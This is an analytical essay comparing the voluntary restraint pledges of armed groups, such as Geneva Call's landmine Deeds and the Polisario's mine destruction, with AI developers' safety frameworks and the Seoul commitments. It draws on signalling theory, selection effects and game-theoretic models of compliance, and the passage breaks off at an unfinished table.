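# Why armed groups and AI developers bind themselves to restraint without binding law

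## What it means to promise restraint without a treaty or a regulator

Armed groups, meaning organised non-state forces that fight a government or another group, sometimes publicly promise to give up a weapon or a practice. AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, make similar promises about what they will train or release. Such a promise is a pledge if the actor had no legal duty to make it. Armed groups have made pledges since at least the 1950s, and AI developers have made most of theirs since 2023.

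The Polisario Front, which disputes Morocco's claim to Western Sahara, signed a pledge in 2005 to ban anti-personnel mines. The Swiss organisation Geneva Call oversees the pledge, and its notice *Final destruction of 2,485 stockpiled anti-personnel mines in Western Sahara* reports that the Front had destroyed 20,493 mines from its stores by January 2019. Morocco had made no matching promise, and Geneva Call was still urging it to join the ban twenty years after the 1991 ceasefire.

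In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), since revised, the AI company Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as a set of protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting", so its competitors remained free to continue even if it paused.

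In both cases an actor gave up, or offered to give up, an advantage that nobody could force it to surrender. The size of that advantage is harder to judge. Both sides in Western Sahara used mines heavily until the 1991 ceasefire, but Landmine Monitor's *Western Sahara*, a country profile from 2022, records no substantiated allegation of mine use since then. The Polisario therefore gave up mines it held in reserve rather than a weapon it used daily. Anthropic gave up little on the day it published its promise, because the pause would apply only to future models. What an actor loses by keeping its pledge (a weapon, recruits, time, market position) can be very different at the signing and ten years later.

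### The legal position of armed groups

An armed group that makes a pledge during an internal war is already subject to international humanitarian law, which limits how parties fight and protects people who are not fighting, in internal wars as well as wars between states. The central rule for internal wars is Common Article 3, so named because it appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. *Increasing Respect for International Humanitarian Law in Non-International Armed Conflicts* (Mack 2008), a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out its terms. "Each Party to the conflict" must treat humanely anyone who takes no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or can no longer fight because of wounds. The article prohibits murder, torture, hostage-taking, humiliating treatment, and executions without a proper trial, and it requires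 the parties to collect and care for the wounded. It applies once the parties have some organisation and a chain of command and the violence has reached a minimum intensity, which excludes riots.

According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, Common Article 3 is the only universally applicable treaty provision that sets minimum protections in internal wars, and it also binds armed groups. Fortin (2026) observes in *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it* that the ICRC kept most of its earlier interpretation when it revised its commentary on the article in 2025. One addition confirms that a private company can be a party to an internal war if it meets the same criteria as any other organised group. A company that trains AI models and does no fighting falls far short of those criteria.

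Two further bodies of rules can bind an armed group. Additional Protocol II of 1977 has more detailed protections, but it applies only where the state has ratified it and the group controls enough territory to run sustained operations. Customary law, which develops from state practice, fills many of the gaps and binds every party to an internal war.

Armed groups cannot join the treaties because only states can ratify them, and, as Geneva Call (2023) points out, armed groups have no part in creating the rules either. Polisario officials, for example, have stated since 1999 that they would adhere to the Mine Ban Treaty if they could, but the state that the Polisario proclaimed cannot accede because it has no official representation at the United Nations. In 2014 the Polisario sent the treaty's secretariat a voluntary report of the kind that member states file, listing 10,485 mines still in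 its stockpile.

The exclusion gives armed groups an argument for ignoring the law. Mack reports that some refuse to recognise rules written by states, or deny that a promise by the government they are fighting can bind them. The ICRC rejects this argument, but the law offers fighters little in return for accepting its rules. Unless their group wins, fighters who have obeyed every humanitarian rule still face prosecution at home for taking up arms.

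A pledge does not change an armed group's legal status. Common Article 3 ends with a provision that applying it does not affect the legal status of the parties, and pledges usually borrow this formula. For example, the president of Puntland, a self-declared autonomous region of Somalia, signed a landmine pledge in 2002 whose sixth clause rules out any effect on legal status (the full text is in ICRC's *Geneva Call, Puntland State of Somalia Adhering to a Total Ban*). Governments need this reassurance because many of them fear that any agreement with an armed group will give it legitimacy. A group may still hope for political credit, and critics of such pledges suspect that motive. Mack replies that states also ratify treaties for political reasons, and nobody refuses their signatures because of it.

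Pledges differ in how much they add to the law. Common Article 3 already forbids armed groups to take hostages, so when a group promises not to, only the act of promising is voluntary. A group that promises never to use, make or keep an anti-personnel mine goes further, because the total ban comes from the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which it cannot join. A study that counts both as pledges mixes restatements of existing duties with new limits that groups have chosen to accept.

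### The forms a pledge takes

The simplest form is the unilateral declaration, in which a group commits itself to humanitarian rules in its own words. In 1956, during the Algerian war, the National Liberation Front (FLN) declared that it would respect Common Article 3. Groups issue these declarations on their own initiative or at the request of the ICRC or another organisation.

A Deed of Commitment is a standard text on one humanitarian subject. An armed group signs it with Geneva Call and accepts outside monitoring. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army was the first to sign one, on landmines, in 2001. Later Deeds cover children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. Geneva Call explains that a Deed is still legally a unilateral declaration, but the group must accept the whole text as written. According to Geneva Call's *About us*, by 2019 the organisation had worked with more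 than 120 armed groups and de facto authorities, and more than 60 of them had signed at least one Deed.

A code of conduct is a set of rules that a group issues to its own fighters, usually with punishments attached. In the mid-1990s the Sudan Allied Forces distributed a ten-point code after discussions with the ICRC, and training sessions for the group's members followed. Mack notes that codes are less public than declarations but can lead to better conduct, because fighters may take an order from their own commanders more seriously than a rule from outside. Some codes refer only to local custom, not to international law.

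In a bilateral agreement, the group and its opponent both take on obligations. The government of El Salvador and the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) signed one in San José in 1990, promising to comply with Common Article 3, Additional Protocol II and a range of human rights norms. Each side has an added reason to comply, since the other's restraint depends partly on its own. Such agreements are less common than other forms, and one likely reason is the fear of conferring legitimacy.

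A UN action plan is an agreement between the United Nations and an armed force or group that the UN has listed for violations against children. The force or group commits to ending those violations. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines signed an action plan on the recruitment and use of children in 2009.

AI developers make two main kinds of pledge, safety frameworks and pause commitments. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's 2023 policy is an example, and it included a pause commitment, a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready. The closest equivalent to a safety framework among armed groups is the code of conduct, because the organisation that must obey the rules also writes them, though a framework is public from the start.

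The second form is a joint pledge to a government. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, had agreed to the same commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each signatory to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The signatories promise that, "in the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below those thresholds.

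Like the landmine Deed of Commitment, the Seoul text has many signatories, but it leaves more to each of them. Every group that signs the Deed accepts the same ban and agrees to inspections. The Seoul signatories each choose their own thresholds, and on outside scrutiny they promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing them. Two companies could both honour the Seoul text while stopping at very different levels of risk, or while only one of them admitted outside assessors.

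For an AI developer, "outside binding regulation" means that no law required the company to make its promise and no regulator set the level of risk at which it must stop. The phrase fits the promises of 2023 and 2024 better than later ones, because California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on AI safety. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's law still lets companies design their own risk practices.

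### Pledging, complying and lasting

People who ask whether pledges "work" are usually asking several questions at once. It helps to separate who pledges, who complies, and whether the pledge lasts.

Asking who pledges means asking why one group decides to sign while a neighbouring group fighting the same army does not. Compliance is conduct that matches the pledge, whatever the reason. A group complies with a mine ban even if it has no mines or would have discarded them anyway. A pledge is durable if it stays in force and the actor keeps it even when doing so puts the actor at a disadvantage.

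Promises of restraint do not always coincide with restraint in practice. In 1992, at the ICRC's invitation, the parties to the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina signed a detailed agreement in which they promised to investigate violations and punish those responsible, but Mack concedes that it did little to prevent violations. The Polisario, on the available record, had stopped using mines fourteen years before it signed anything. After signing, it destroyed its stockpile in eight rounds over thirteen years.

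A pause commitment is harder to assess because it is conditional. Until a developer builds a model that its safeguards cannot handle, it can keep the promise by carrying on as usual. Even years of compliance are therefore almost no evidence of whether it would pause when the promise required it.

A pledge can also end without anyone breaking it. The Seoul text allows signatories' approaches to "evolve" if they publish the changes and give their reasons. A developer that raises a threshold, announces the change and stays under the new threshold has complied throughout, but its original promise has not lasted. An armed group cannot edit a Deed of Commitment this way, so observers of armed groups mainly need to look for breaches, while observers of developers also need to compare successive versions of the text.

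### The selection effect

If groups that sign a pledge behave better than groups that do not, the reason may be that the signatories already differed from the others before they signed. Such a difference is called a selection effect when an observer mistakes it for the effect of the pledge.

An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Of 100 armed groups, 40 are disciplined and 60 are loosely organised. Among the disciplined groups, 80% avoid using landmines, compared with 20% of the loose ones. Then 30 of the disciplined groups and 10 of the loose ones sign a ban, but signing changes nobody's behaviour.

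| | Signed | Signed and avoid mines | Did not sign | Did not sign and avoid mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplined groups | 30 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| Loose groups | 10 | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| All groups | 40 | 26 (65%) | 60 | 18 (30%) |

Signatories avoid mines more than twice as often as non-signatories, but the pledge contributes nothing to this gap of 35 percentage points. The gap exists because most signatories are disciplined and most non-signatories are not. It disappears among disciplined groups, where 24 of 30 signatories and 8 of 10 non-signatories avoid mines, or 80% of each. If signing raised the share that avoid mines by 10 points among both disciplined and loose signatories, the raw comparison would show 75% against 30%. An observer relying on that comparison would report an effect of 45 points, more than four times the true one.

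Geneva Call lets an armed group sign a Deed of Commitment only if the group has a clear chain of command, through which orders reach every level, and Geneva Call's staff have unimpeded access to the territory the group controls. These conditions are sensible for a promise that Geneva Call intends to monitor, but they also select in advance the groups most able to keep it.

Selection can also make a commitment look less effective than it is. A UN action plan is open only to parties that the UN has listed for violations against children, so its signatories start with bad records. If 20 listed groups sign and 10 stop recruiting children, the signatories as a whole will still look far worse than groups that never recruited children. The fair comparison is with listed groups that did not sign.

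Researchers can match similar groups only on traits they can observe, such as command structure and control of territory. They usually cannot observe a leadership's private decision to give up mines, yet a group may sign precisely because its leaders have already made that decision. The same problem arises with AI developers. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had already committed to many of the measures listed for its current models, so finding those measures in place after publication is weak evidence that the policy caused them. The Seoul announcement also covered only sixteen organisations, too few to allow much sorting into types, whereas a researcher studying armed groups may have a hundred cases.

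## Why an actor would make and keep a promise that no court enforces

When no court will punish a broken pledge, an actor will keep its word only if someone else would penalize a breach or if it wants to keep its word anyway. Researchers disagree about which matters more. Some emphasize outsiders, who can withdraw money or recognition, or the enemy, who can respond in kind. Others emphasize motives within the group, since commanders may want restraint for military reasons and fighters may believe in it. These explanations lead to different predictions about who pledges and when pledges fail, so evidence can help choose between them, although most groups probably have several motives at once.

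### Costly signals

A promise is easy to make, so a promise alone is weak evidence of what the speaker will do. As Reiter recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), the economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the 1950s, when the United States was trying to convince others that it would go to war to defend its interests around the world. He argued that states can make a commitment more believable by tying their own hands, that is, by making it hard for themselves to back out.

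Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make a commitment credible, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader who ties hands makes it harmful to break the commitment later, for example by making it so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. A leader who sinks costs spends money at the start, for example by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next. Fearon wrote about states in a crisis, but armed groups can do both. A group that destroys its landmines in front of inspectors has sunk a cost. A group that signs a Deed of Commitment and lets Geneva Call monitor it has tied its hands, because outsiders are more likely to discover a breach and hold it against the group. An AI developer that publishes a pause commitment also ties its hands, but it spends almost nothing upfront.

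In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Only sincere leaders find the sacrifice or risk worthwhile, and the audience can work this out, so a bluffer gains nothing by sending the signal. If the models apply to pledges, actors who gave something up at the outset, or exposed themselves to later punishment, will keep their word more often than actors who only issued a statement. Fearon noted that real cases do not always fit the model, and asked why.

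Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilisation costs money regardless of the outcome and also improves the chance of winning a war. When his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. Audiences may also read signals less carefully than the theory requires. In experiments for *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) randomly gave some participants high resolve. They were more likely to sink costs, but the people receiving the signal did not back down as the senders had expected. A sincere group that gives up something valuable may therefore still fail to convince anyone. However, Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs and reducible costs to the two existing types of signal, and finds in experiments that all four can improve credibility when the costs are high.

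### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) assumes that states are selfish and have no particular respect for law. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, sets out Guzman's three reasons why such states often comply anyway. They fear that others will stop cooperating in return (reciprocity), punish them (retaliation), or no longer trust them enough to make agreements (reputation). Guzman gives most weight to reputation. On his account, a state complies if the reputational gain exceeds all other gains from breaking its commitment.

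Compliance should therefore fail when the stakes are high, as they are in matters of security, and when an actor has little reputation left to lose or does not expect to need anyone's trust. It should also fail when outsiders cannot tell whether the actor has broken its promise. Some actors would also rather be known as tough than as reliable. An armed group fighting for survival can meet several of these conditions, which makes reputation a weaker restraint on it than on an ordinary state.

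Reciprocity works best for prisoners, since each side usually holds some of the other's fighters. Olivier Bangerter, a former ICRC adviser who met members of about sixty armed groups, gives examples in the International Review of the Red Cross' *Understanding armed groups and the applicable law* (2011). The National Liberation Army (ELN) in Colombia and Maoist fighters in Nepal both said they treated captured soldiers well because they hoped to influence how the army behaved. Also in Colombia, a unit of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) treated a captured soldier well and soon released him. The soldier later saw one of his captors in town and did not report him, which persuaded the local commander that treating prisoners decently could benefit the group.

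Other promises have less to do with reciprocity. A government cannot sensibly respond to the recruitment of child soldiers by recruiting children itself. The Polisario Front destroyed its mines even though Morocco had made no matching promise, so reciprocity cannot explain its decision.

Retaliation also harms the punisher, so everyone who benefits from a rule would like someone else to enforce it. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and argues that enforcement is still more likely than Guzman allows, particularly when one powerful actor cares a great deal about the rule. The sanctioner compares the harm it suffers from a violation with the material losses it would take by punishing, plus any political damage if others regard the punishment as aggression. Suppose a foreign sponsor loses 8 points when an armed group it supports breaks a pledge, and would lose 5 by cutting off support.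 It will cut off support. If objections from its allies would add another 4 to that loss, it will do nothing, even though the breach is just as serious. Any estimate of the penalty for breaking a pledge therefore has to include what the punisher would lose by imposing it.

### Legitimacy before an audience

Jo (2015), in *Compliant Rebels*, argues that armed groups comply with international law when they seek legitimacy from audiences at home and abroad who care about human rights. The argument would be circular if a group's good behaviour were the only evidence that it wanted legitimacy, so Jo uses three other signs: a focus on a political programme, close ties to a civilian community, and foreign sponsors who care about human rights. Jo expects groups with these features to comply more than groups that put military gains first, have no civilian constituency, or depend on sponsors who do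 not mind abuses.

The FMLN in El Salvador fits the description. Two years before it signed the San José Agreement, it published a document arguing that its methods of fighting were consistent with humanitarian norms, and after the war it became a political party. It also kidnapped people and killed government sympathisers, although a UN truth commission attributed the vast majority of abuses to the Salvadoran military. Jo contrasts it with the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) in Sierra Leone, which massacred 6,000 people during a three-week operation in the capital in January 1999 and won 2% of the vote in a later election. The contrast doesn't establish whether the FMLN held back because it needed popular support or gained that support by holding back.

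In *Weapon of the Weak?*, Jo, Alley and colleagues (2017) apply the same idea to pledging. Armed groups compete for authority with the government and often with each other, and a pledge lets a group stand out as a serious political actor. Drafting and negotiating a pledge takes staff and money, and afterwards the group may look weak to people it wants to frighten. Strong groups have the resources and can risk looking weak, so they should be more likely to pledge. Groups that want their own state should also be more likely to pledge, because they need outsiders to recognise it.

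Jo and colleagues add, less flatteringly, that strong groups also pledge because they know they can easily go back on a promise if it suits them. This is nearly the opposite of pledging in order to bind oneself. If they are right, strength should be a good predictor of whether a group pledges, but not of whether its pledge lasts.

### Discipline, civilian support and conviction

Many commanders told Bangerter that restraint helped them to fight. Looting scatters a unit, so its commander cannot use it for a time, and fighters who have got used to looting are hard to lead. A group that mistreats civilians loses food, recruits and information, and may drive those civilians to the other side. Enemy soldiers who expect torture or death if captured will hold out for as long as they can. Mines can also endanger the group that lays them, as happened when FARC units placed mines around their camps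 at night and failed to remove them in the morning.

If this explanation is correct, a group should show most restraint toward the people it depends on. The National Resistance Army in Uganda had few weapons and no safe territory to retreat to, and in December 1981 it issued an extensive code of conduct that covered the treatment of civilians. The RUF is a better test because its general record was so bad. The Special Court for Sierra Leone found that where the group had fairly stable control, it systematically punished crimes against civilians to secure civilians' loyalty.

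Restraint of this kind can also be expected to begin before any pledge. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), for example, had already stopped using mines when it signed the landmine Deed in 2001. Crediting the Deed with that restraint would overlook the selection effect.

Military self-interest can also work against restraint, so a pledge that rests on military advantage is likely to last only as long as the advantage does. A former leader of an armed group in Africa accepted Bangerter's point that child soldiers are hard to command, but answered with the proverb that a large fire needs a lot of wood, meaning that more fighters were worth the trouble. Bangerter also found that groups may allow practices they used to reject once they think their immediate survival is at stake.

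Conviction should be more durable, because an actor who believes that an act is wrong has a reason to avoid it even when nobody is watching. Restraint should then depend more on what fighters have learned than on how closely outsiders monitor them. Bangerter regards self-image as one of the strongest reasons for respecting humanitarian law, and image abroad as secondary for most groups. Anne Itto, a senior official of the Sudanese movement, said the movement had realised that it could not claim to fight for the people of southern Sudan while failing to protect them from its own troops. The ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint* treats socialisation, the process by which people come to accept a group's norms, as the key to restraint.

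This is the hardest explanation to test, because it relies heavily on what members of armed groups say about themselves. They have reason to present themselves well to an ICRC delegate, and Bangerter agrees that some groups use humanitarian language only for public relations. Armed groups can also use their convictions to justify abuse. In 1997 the RUF admitted to atrocities and said that only brutal means could have uprooted a rotten system.

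### A game between a government and an armed group

Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues (2018), in *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors*, combine several of these motives in one formal model with two players, a government and an armed group in an unresolved conflict. The government can sign the Ottawa Treaty, and the group can sign Geneva Call's landmine Deed.

1. Chance determines whether each player is the type that will comply after signing or the type that will cheat. Each knows its own type but not the other's.
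2. The government signs or declines.
3. The armed group signs or declines.
4. If only the group has signed, the government gets a second chance.
5. Those who have signed decide at the same time whether to comply.

The players' choices affect three parts of their payoffs. (A fourth, the general harm of being at war, is constant.) A player that gives up mines suffers a military disadvantage, w, and its opponent gains the same amount. A signatory that keeps using mines loses c if monitors catch it. The government gains r in reputation if it signs first and nothing if it signs after the group. If the group signs and the government refuses, the government loses 2r.

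A signatory complies if c is greater than w, and cheats otherwise. Gleditsch and colleagues call the two types "nice" and "mean", but they differ in what they stand to lose, not in character. The type that complies has c = 2w, and the type that cheats has c = w/2. These values come from the proofs in the manuscript's appendix. The main text swaps them, and so also mixes up what each player believes about the other.

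An example with invented numbers shows why the group never signs once the government has. Suppose that restraint lowers the government's payoff by 10 and the armed group's by 8. A cheating-type group would then lose 4 by cheating, and a complying-type group would lose 16. The table gives the group's payoff when the government has signed.

| Armed group's choice | If the government complies | If the government cheats |
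|---|---|---|
| Does not sign | 10 | 0 |
| Signs and complies | 2 | −8 |
| Signs and cheats (cheating type) | 6 | −4 |
| Signs and cheats (complying type) | −6 | −16 |

Not signing is best for the group in both columns, because signing would make the group worse off without changing what the government does. The government's choice depends only on its own c and w. If it gives up its mines, the group benefits whether or not it signs, and if it cheats, the group's signature will not stop it.

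If the government has declined to sign, however, the group can use its own signature to push it into the treaty. Suppose r is 6. If the government still refuses after the group signs, it loses 12. It would lose only 10 by signing and complying, so it signs. Signing is worthwhile for the group if the government is likely to comply. If the group puts that chance at 90%, it expects to gain 9 from the government's restraint, more than the 8 it gives up.

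The government may even delay signing on purpose. Signing first would gain it 6 in reputation, but the armed group would then never sign. If the government waits, it gives up the 6 but may obtain the group's restraint, worth 8. Waiting is the better choice if the government thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the group will comply, so governments should wait for groups they trust. The main text of the manuscript predicts the reverse, that governments are less likely to sign when the group seems unlikely to comply. The discrepancy appears to come from the swapped labels.

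The model also predicts that groups will sign a pledge of restraint more readily when they give up little by it. Gleditsch and colleagues argue that mines are most valuable for defending territory, so a group that controls territory should be less likely to sign a mine ban. Jo and colleagues expect territorial control to make pledges more likely, because a group that governs people has more to gain from looking like a government. Both predictions could hold, since a mine ban is only one kind of pledge and a group that controls territory might refuse it while signing others.

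### The margin between keeping and breaking a pledge

The condition for compliance, c > w, is easier to apply if c is split into the penalty for a breach and the chance that someone detects it. For an armed group that has promised to give up mines, for example, the penalty might be lost funding, lost recruits or a lost place at peace talks.

| Situation | Cost of restraint (w) | Penalty | Chance of detection | Expected cost of cheating (c) | Result |
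|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | 10 | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 | Broken |
| Better monitoring | 10 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 | Kept |
| Mines become more useful | 15 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 | Broken |
| The audience loses interest | 10 | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 | Broken |

With a penalty of 25 and a cost of restraint of 10, the group will keep its promise only if the chance of detection is above 0.4. If the cost rises to 15, the chance has to be above 0.6. If the cost reaches 25, even certain detection is not enough, and the penalty would have to be larger.

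In Gleditsch and colleagues' model, players decide once whether to comply, and w and c are fixed. Real pledges last for years, during which an offensive may make mines more useful, a sponsor may lose interest or inspectors may lose access. How long a pledge lasts therefore depends on how far c exceeds w and how much either changes. In the second row of the table, the margin is only 2.5, and a modest change in the war would remove it. If the penalty were 60, c would be 30 and the pledge would survive even if w doubled.

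An outsider who sees a group complying learns that the group would lose more than it would gain by breaking its promise at that moment, but not how much more. Ten years of compliance may mean that this margin was wide, or only that the group was never seriously tempted. An AI developer that has promised to pause development under certain conditions has almost nothing to gain by breaking the promise until it first requires a pause. The gain may then rise very quickly, especially if a competitor is about to release a new model.

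Military self-interest lowers w. If discipline and civilian support make restraint useful in itself, w is small or even negative, and the pledge needs no penalty. Conviction adds a loss from cheating that does not depend on detection. If breaking its word would also lose the group in the first row 6 points in self-respect or in the loyalty of its own fighters, its total loss from cheating would rise from 7.5 to 13.5, and it would keep the pledge despite weak monitoring.

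### Cheats, indifferent audiences and the price of refusing

An actor that does not intend to keep a pledge gives up the least by making it. In the example above, with the government still outside the treaty, an armed group of the complying type gives up 8 by signing, while one of the cheating type gives up only 4. Signing is worthwhile for the complying type only if it believes the government is at least 80% likely to comply, but the cheating type needs only 40%. If a group's estimate falls between those figures, it would want to sign only if it is the cheating type. Gleditsch and colleagues acknowledge in a note that mostly cheating groups sign first in one of their equilibria, but they built no hypothesis on this because it depends on very particular conditions.

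A government's signature can also fail to show good faith. Suppose mines matter so much to the armed group that it will never sign. A government that would comply loses 10 by signing and gains 6 in reputation, so it stays out, while one that plans to cheat loses only 5 for the same gain, so it signs. An observer who took the signature as a sign of good faith would be wrong every time. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff, because the signal separates the sincere from the rest. Here the audience rewards the signature itself, before anyone has complied. A pledge is more informative if the reward comes later, or if signing requires something a cheat would not want to give, such as access for inspectors.

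Penalties also require an audience that cares. Guzman's pariahs have nothing left to lose, and Jo expects little compliance from groups whose sponsors disregard human rights. But an audience can matter even to a group that has ignored it for years. In 1998 and 1999 the ELN carried out spectacular mass kidnappings in Colombia, partly to get the government's attention. After it seized about fifty people from two restaurants near Cali in September 2000, Colombians turned against the practice so strongly that an ELN member later described the result to Bangerter as a "total disaster". The ELN had misjudged the penalty and learned this only after incurring it. The compliance condition depends on what an actor expects to lose, which the actor can overestimate or underestimate.

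The most questionable assumption in Gleditsch and colleagues' model is that an armed group loses no reputation by refusing to sign. They argue that pledges for armed groups are recent and cover few subjects, so nobody yet expects groups to make them. But in an earlier version of the paper (2011), they conceded that groups probably do lose reputation by refusing, and that how much they lose depends on their position. A group close to winning the war, for example, might worry more about civilian victims than others do. They also suggest that groups may value a signature as a rare chance of formal international recognition, a reputational benefit that the model leaves out.

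Including that benefit changes the main result. If a group loses 9 points by refusing, both types will sign even after the government has signed, because either would lose less by signing. This would help explain why a few groups in Burundi, the Philippines and Turkey signed after their governments did. If a group loses only 6 points by refusing, the cheating type signs and the complying type does not. A group with no use for mines will sign for any reward, since it gives up nothing. Pressure on armed groups to sign can therefore increase the number of signatures while lowering the share of signatories that would change their behaviour.

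## What archives of pledges show about which armed groups make them

Theories of pledging disagree about which groups are likely to pledge, and a list of actual pledges can test them. Jo and colleagues expect strong groups, and groups that want their own state, to pledge more often than others. Gleditsch and colleagues expect groups that hold territory to avoid mine bans. The main public list is "Their Words", an online archive that Geneva Call launched in November 2012, according to *Geneva Call Launches First ANSA Database* (2013). ANSA stands for "armed non-state actor".

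### From documents to data

Geneva Call's archive *Their Words* contains armed groups' unilateral declarations, internal rules, and agreements with governments, international bodies and humanitarian organisations. Geneva Call gathered these from the ICRC's archive, its own Deeds of Commitment, peace agreements with humanitarian clauses, and academic publications. In *Through Rebel Eyes*, Jo and Niehaus (2018) put the total at about 500 documents from roughly 170 groups in about 50 countries, up to 2014.

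Most of these documents came out of armed groups' dealings with international organisations or other outsiders. Jo and Niehaus coded 718 entries, counting a document more than once if several groups had signed it, and 515 (72%) were of this kind. The number of such documents rose steeply after 2000. Entries could fall into several categories, with 277 mentioning the Geneva Conventions or general principles of humanitarian law and 121 adapting the rules to local circumstances. The FARC in Colombia, for instance, said that it turned away children who wanted to join, but defended keeping some who had lost their parents in the war and had nowhere else to go.

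For their 2017 working paper, Jo and colleagues matched the archive to an existing dataset of 372 armed groups active between 1974 and 2011. For each year of a group's existence, they recorded whether the group had made any pledge. Fifty-five groups, or 15%, had pledged at least once. That is far fewer than the 170 groups in the archive, partly because the dataset covers only groups whose wars caused at least 25 battle deaths. That threshold excluded 71 documents, including those of small groups in Myanmar such as the Chin National Front.

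A 1 in the data can stand for anything from a monitored Deed to a group's own internal rules, so finding out how much a group promised requires reading the documents. The Taliban's 2006 code of conduct restricted searches of civilian property, but it also included an order to burn down foreign-funded schools whose administrators ignored warnings to close. In 2009, the Taliban dropped that order and added a rule against killing soldiers who surrender.

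*Signaling restraint* (Jo, Alley and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the working paper, reports that about 20% of groups pledged between 1974 and 2010. Covering one year less is unlikely to explain the increase, because with 55 pledging groups, the total would have to fall from 372 to about 275 for the share to reach 20%. The researchers may instead have found pledges by more groups, since Geneva Call keeps adding documents. The difference shows how much the share depends on which groups and documents researchers include.

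### Outside contacts, organisation and peace talks

Jo and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a pledge in a given year varies with each trait when the others stay the same. Their fullest model covers 306 groups and 1,773 group-years (one group observed for one year) and allows for unmeasured differences between groups.

| Comparison | Estimated yearly chance of a pledge |
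|---|---|
| Non-military support from foreign or international non-state actors, against none | About 10%, against 4% |
| Close to a peace agreement, against other years | About 13 points higher |
| High central command, against low | About 6 points higher |
| As strong as the government, against much weaker | About 5 points higher |
| Controls territory, against does not | About 3 points higher |
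| Ten years of conflict, against three | Almost twice as high |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for military strength runs from 0.1 to 13.7 points, so the advantage of strong groups could be substantial or almost nothing. The estimate for territory is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold, and only in the models with the full set of controls. The number of rival groups had no clear effect, although Jo and colleagues had expected competition to encourage pledges.

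Armed groups with support from non-state actors, such as international organisations, religious movements and diaspora communities, tended to make more pledges. Groups that received non-military support from a foreign government had odds of pledging more than 80% lower than groups with no government support. This pattern fits the idea that groups aim pledges at particular audiences, but it is unclear whether support encourages groups to pledge or pledging attracts support.

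The link between peace talks and pledges comes partly from how Jo and colleagues coded the data. They counted a year as close to peace talks if the group signed a peace agreement in that year or the next, and they counted a peace agreement with humanitarian clauses as a pledge. One document could therefore supply both the predictor and the outcome. They respond that 57 of the 127 pledges made near peace talks were not peace agreements. That fairly answers the charge that the link is purely circular, but the 13-point estimate includes the other 70. The measure also leaves out talks that failed, so it cannot show whether groups pledge whenever they negotiate or mainly when negotiations are about to succeed.

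Groups that last longer also have more chances to pledge. If a group has a 4% chance of pledging each year, and the years are independent, it has a 12% chance of pledging at least once in three years and a 34% chance in ten. At 10% a year, the figures are 27% and 65%. Long-lived groups will therefore be overrepresented among those that have ever pledged, even if age doesn't make them more willing. Jo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing years, and they still find that older groups are more likely to pledge in any given year.

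Jo and colleagues shifted their emphasis from military strength to contact with outsiders between the working paper and the published article. They now argue that groups pledge when they have transnational non-military support and a clear organisational structure, especially near peace negotiations. The working paper's estimates fit this argument better than the original one, since the statistical evidence was stronger for non-military support and central command than for military strength.

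### Groups that want their own state

Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, gives more weight to what a group is fighting for. In *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War* (2017), Fazal explains that rebels who overthrow a government take over a state that other countries already recognise. Secessionists who win on the battlefield still have to persuade other countries to recognise a new one, so they have more reason to present themselves as law-abiding. Secessionists make up most of the small number of groups that have formally told the Swiss government they intend to follow the Geneva Conventions, and most of the clients of Independent Diplomat, an organisation that advises groups and governments with little access to diplomacy. Fazal's evidence on pledging consists of such examples and includes no statistical test.

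Jo and colleagues tested the prediction that secessionists are more likely to pledge. They found no such effect in any of their four models, and in the fullest model secessionists were less likely to pledge, though again only at the loosest significance threshold.

Konaev and Fazal (2018) offer a possible explanation in *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?* They summarise a statistical study of the landmine Deed, then forthcoming, in which strong secessionist groups were more likely to sign than weak secessionists or groups with other aims. Strong secessionists were almost 60% more likely to sign than weak ones, so if 10% of weak secessionists signed, about 16% of strong ones would. Konaev and Fazal reason that all secessionists want recognition, but mines are cheap and useful to weak groups, and only a group with better weapons can easily give them up.

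The two results are compatible. If only strong secessionists are unusually willing to pledge, an average over all secessionists may show no effect, because most armed groups are weak. Jo and colleagues also counted groups seeking autonomy, which have less need of international recognition, as secessionists, and they combined mine bans with peace agreements, codes of conduct and everything else in the archive. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Fazal's: wanting a state makes a group more likely to ban mines if it is strong enough to do without them.

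### Who signs first

Gleditsch and colleagues also studied the landmine Deed, but they paired each armed group with the government it was fighting. Their data cover countries where Geneva Call was active between 2000 and 2009.

| Government's position on the Ottawa Treaty | Pairings | Armed group signed the Deed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
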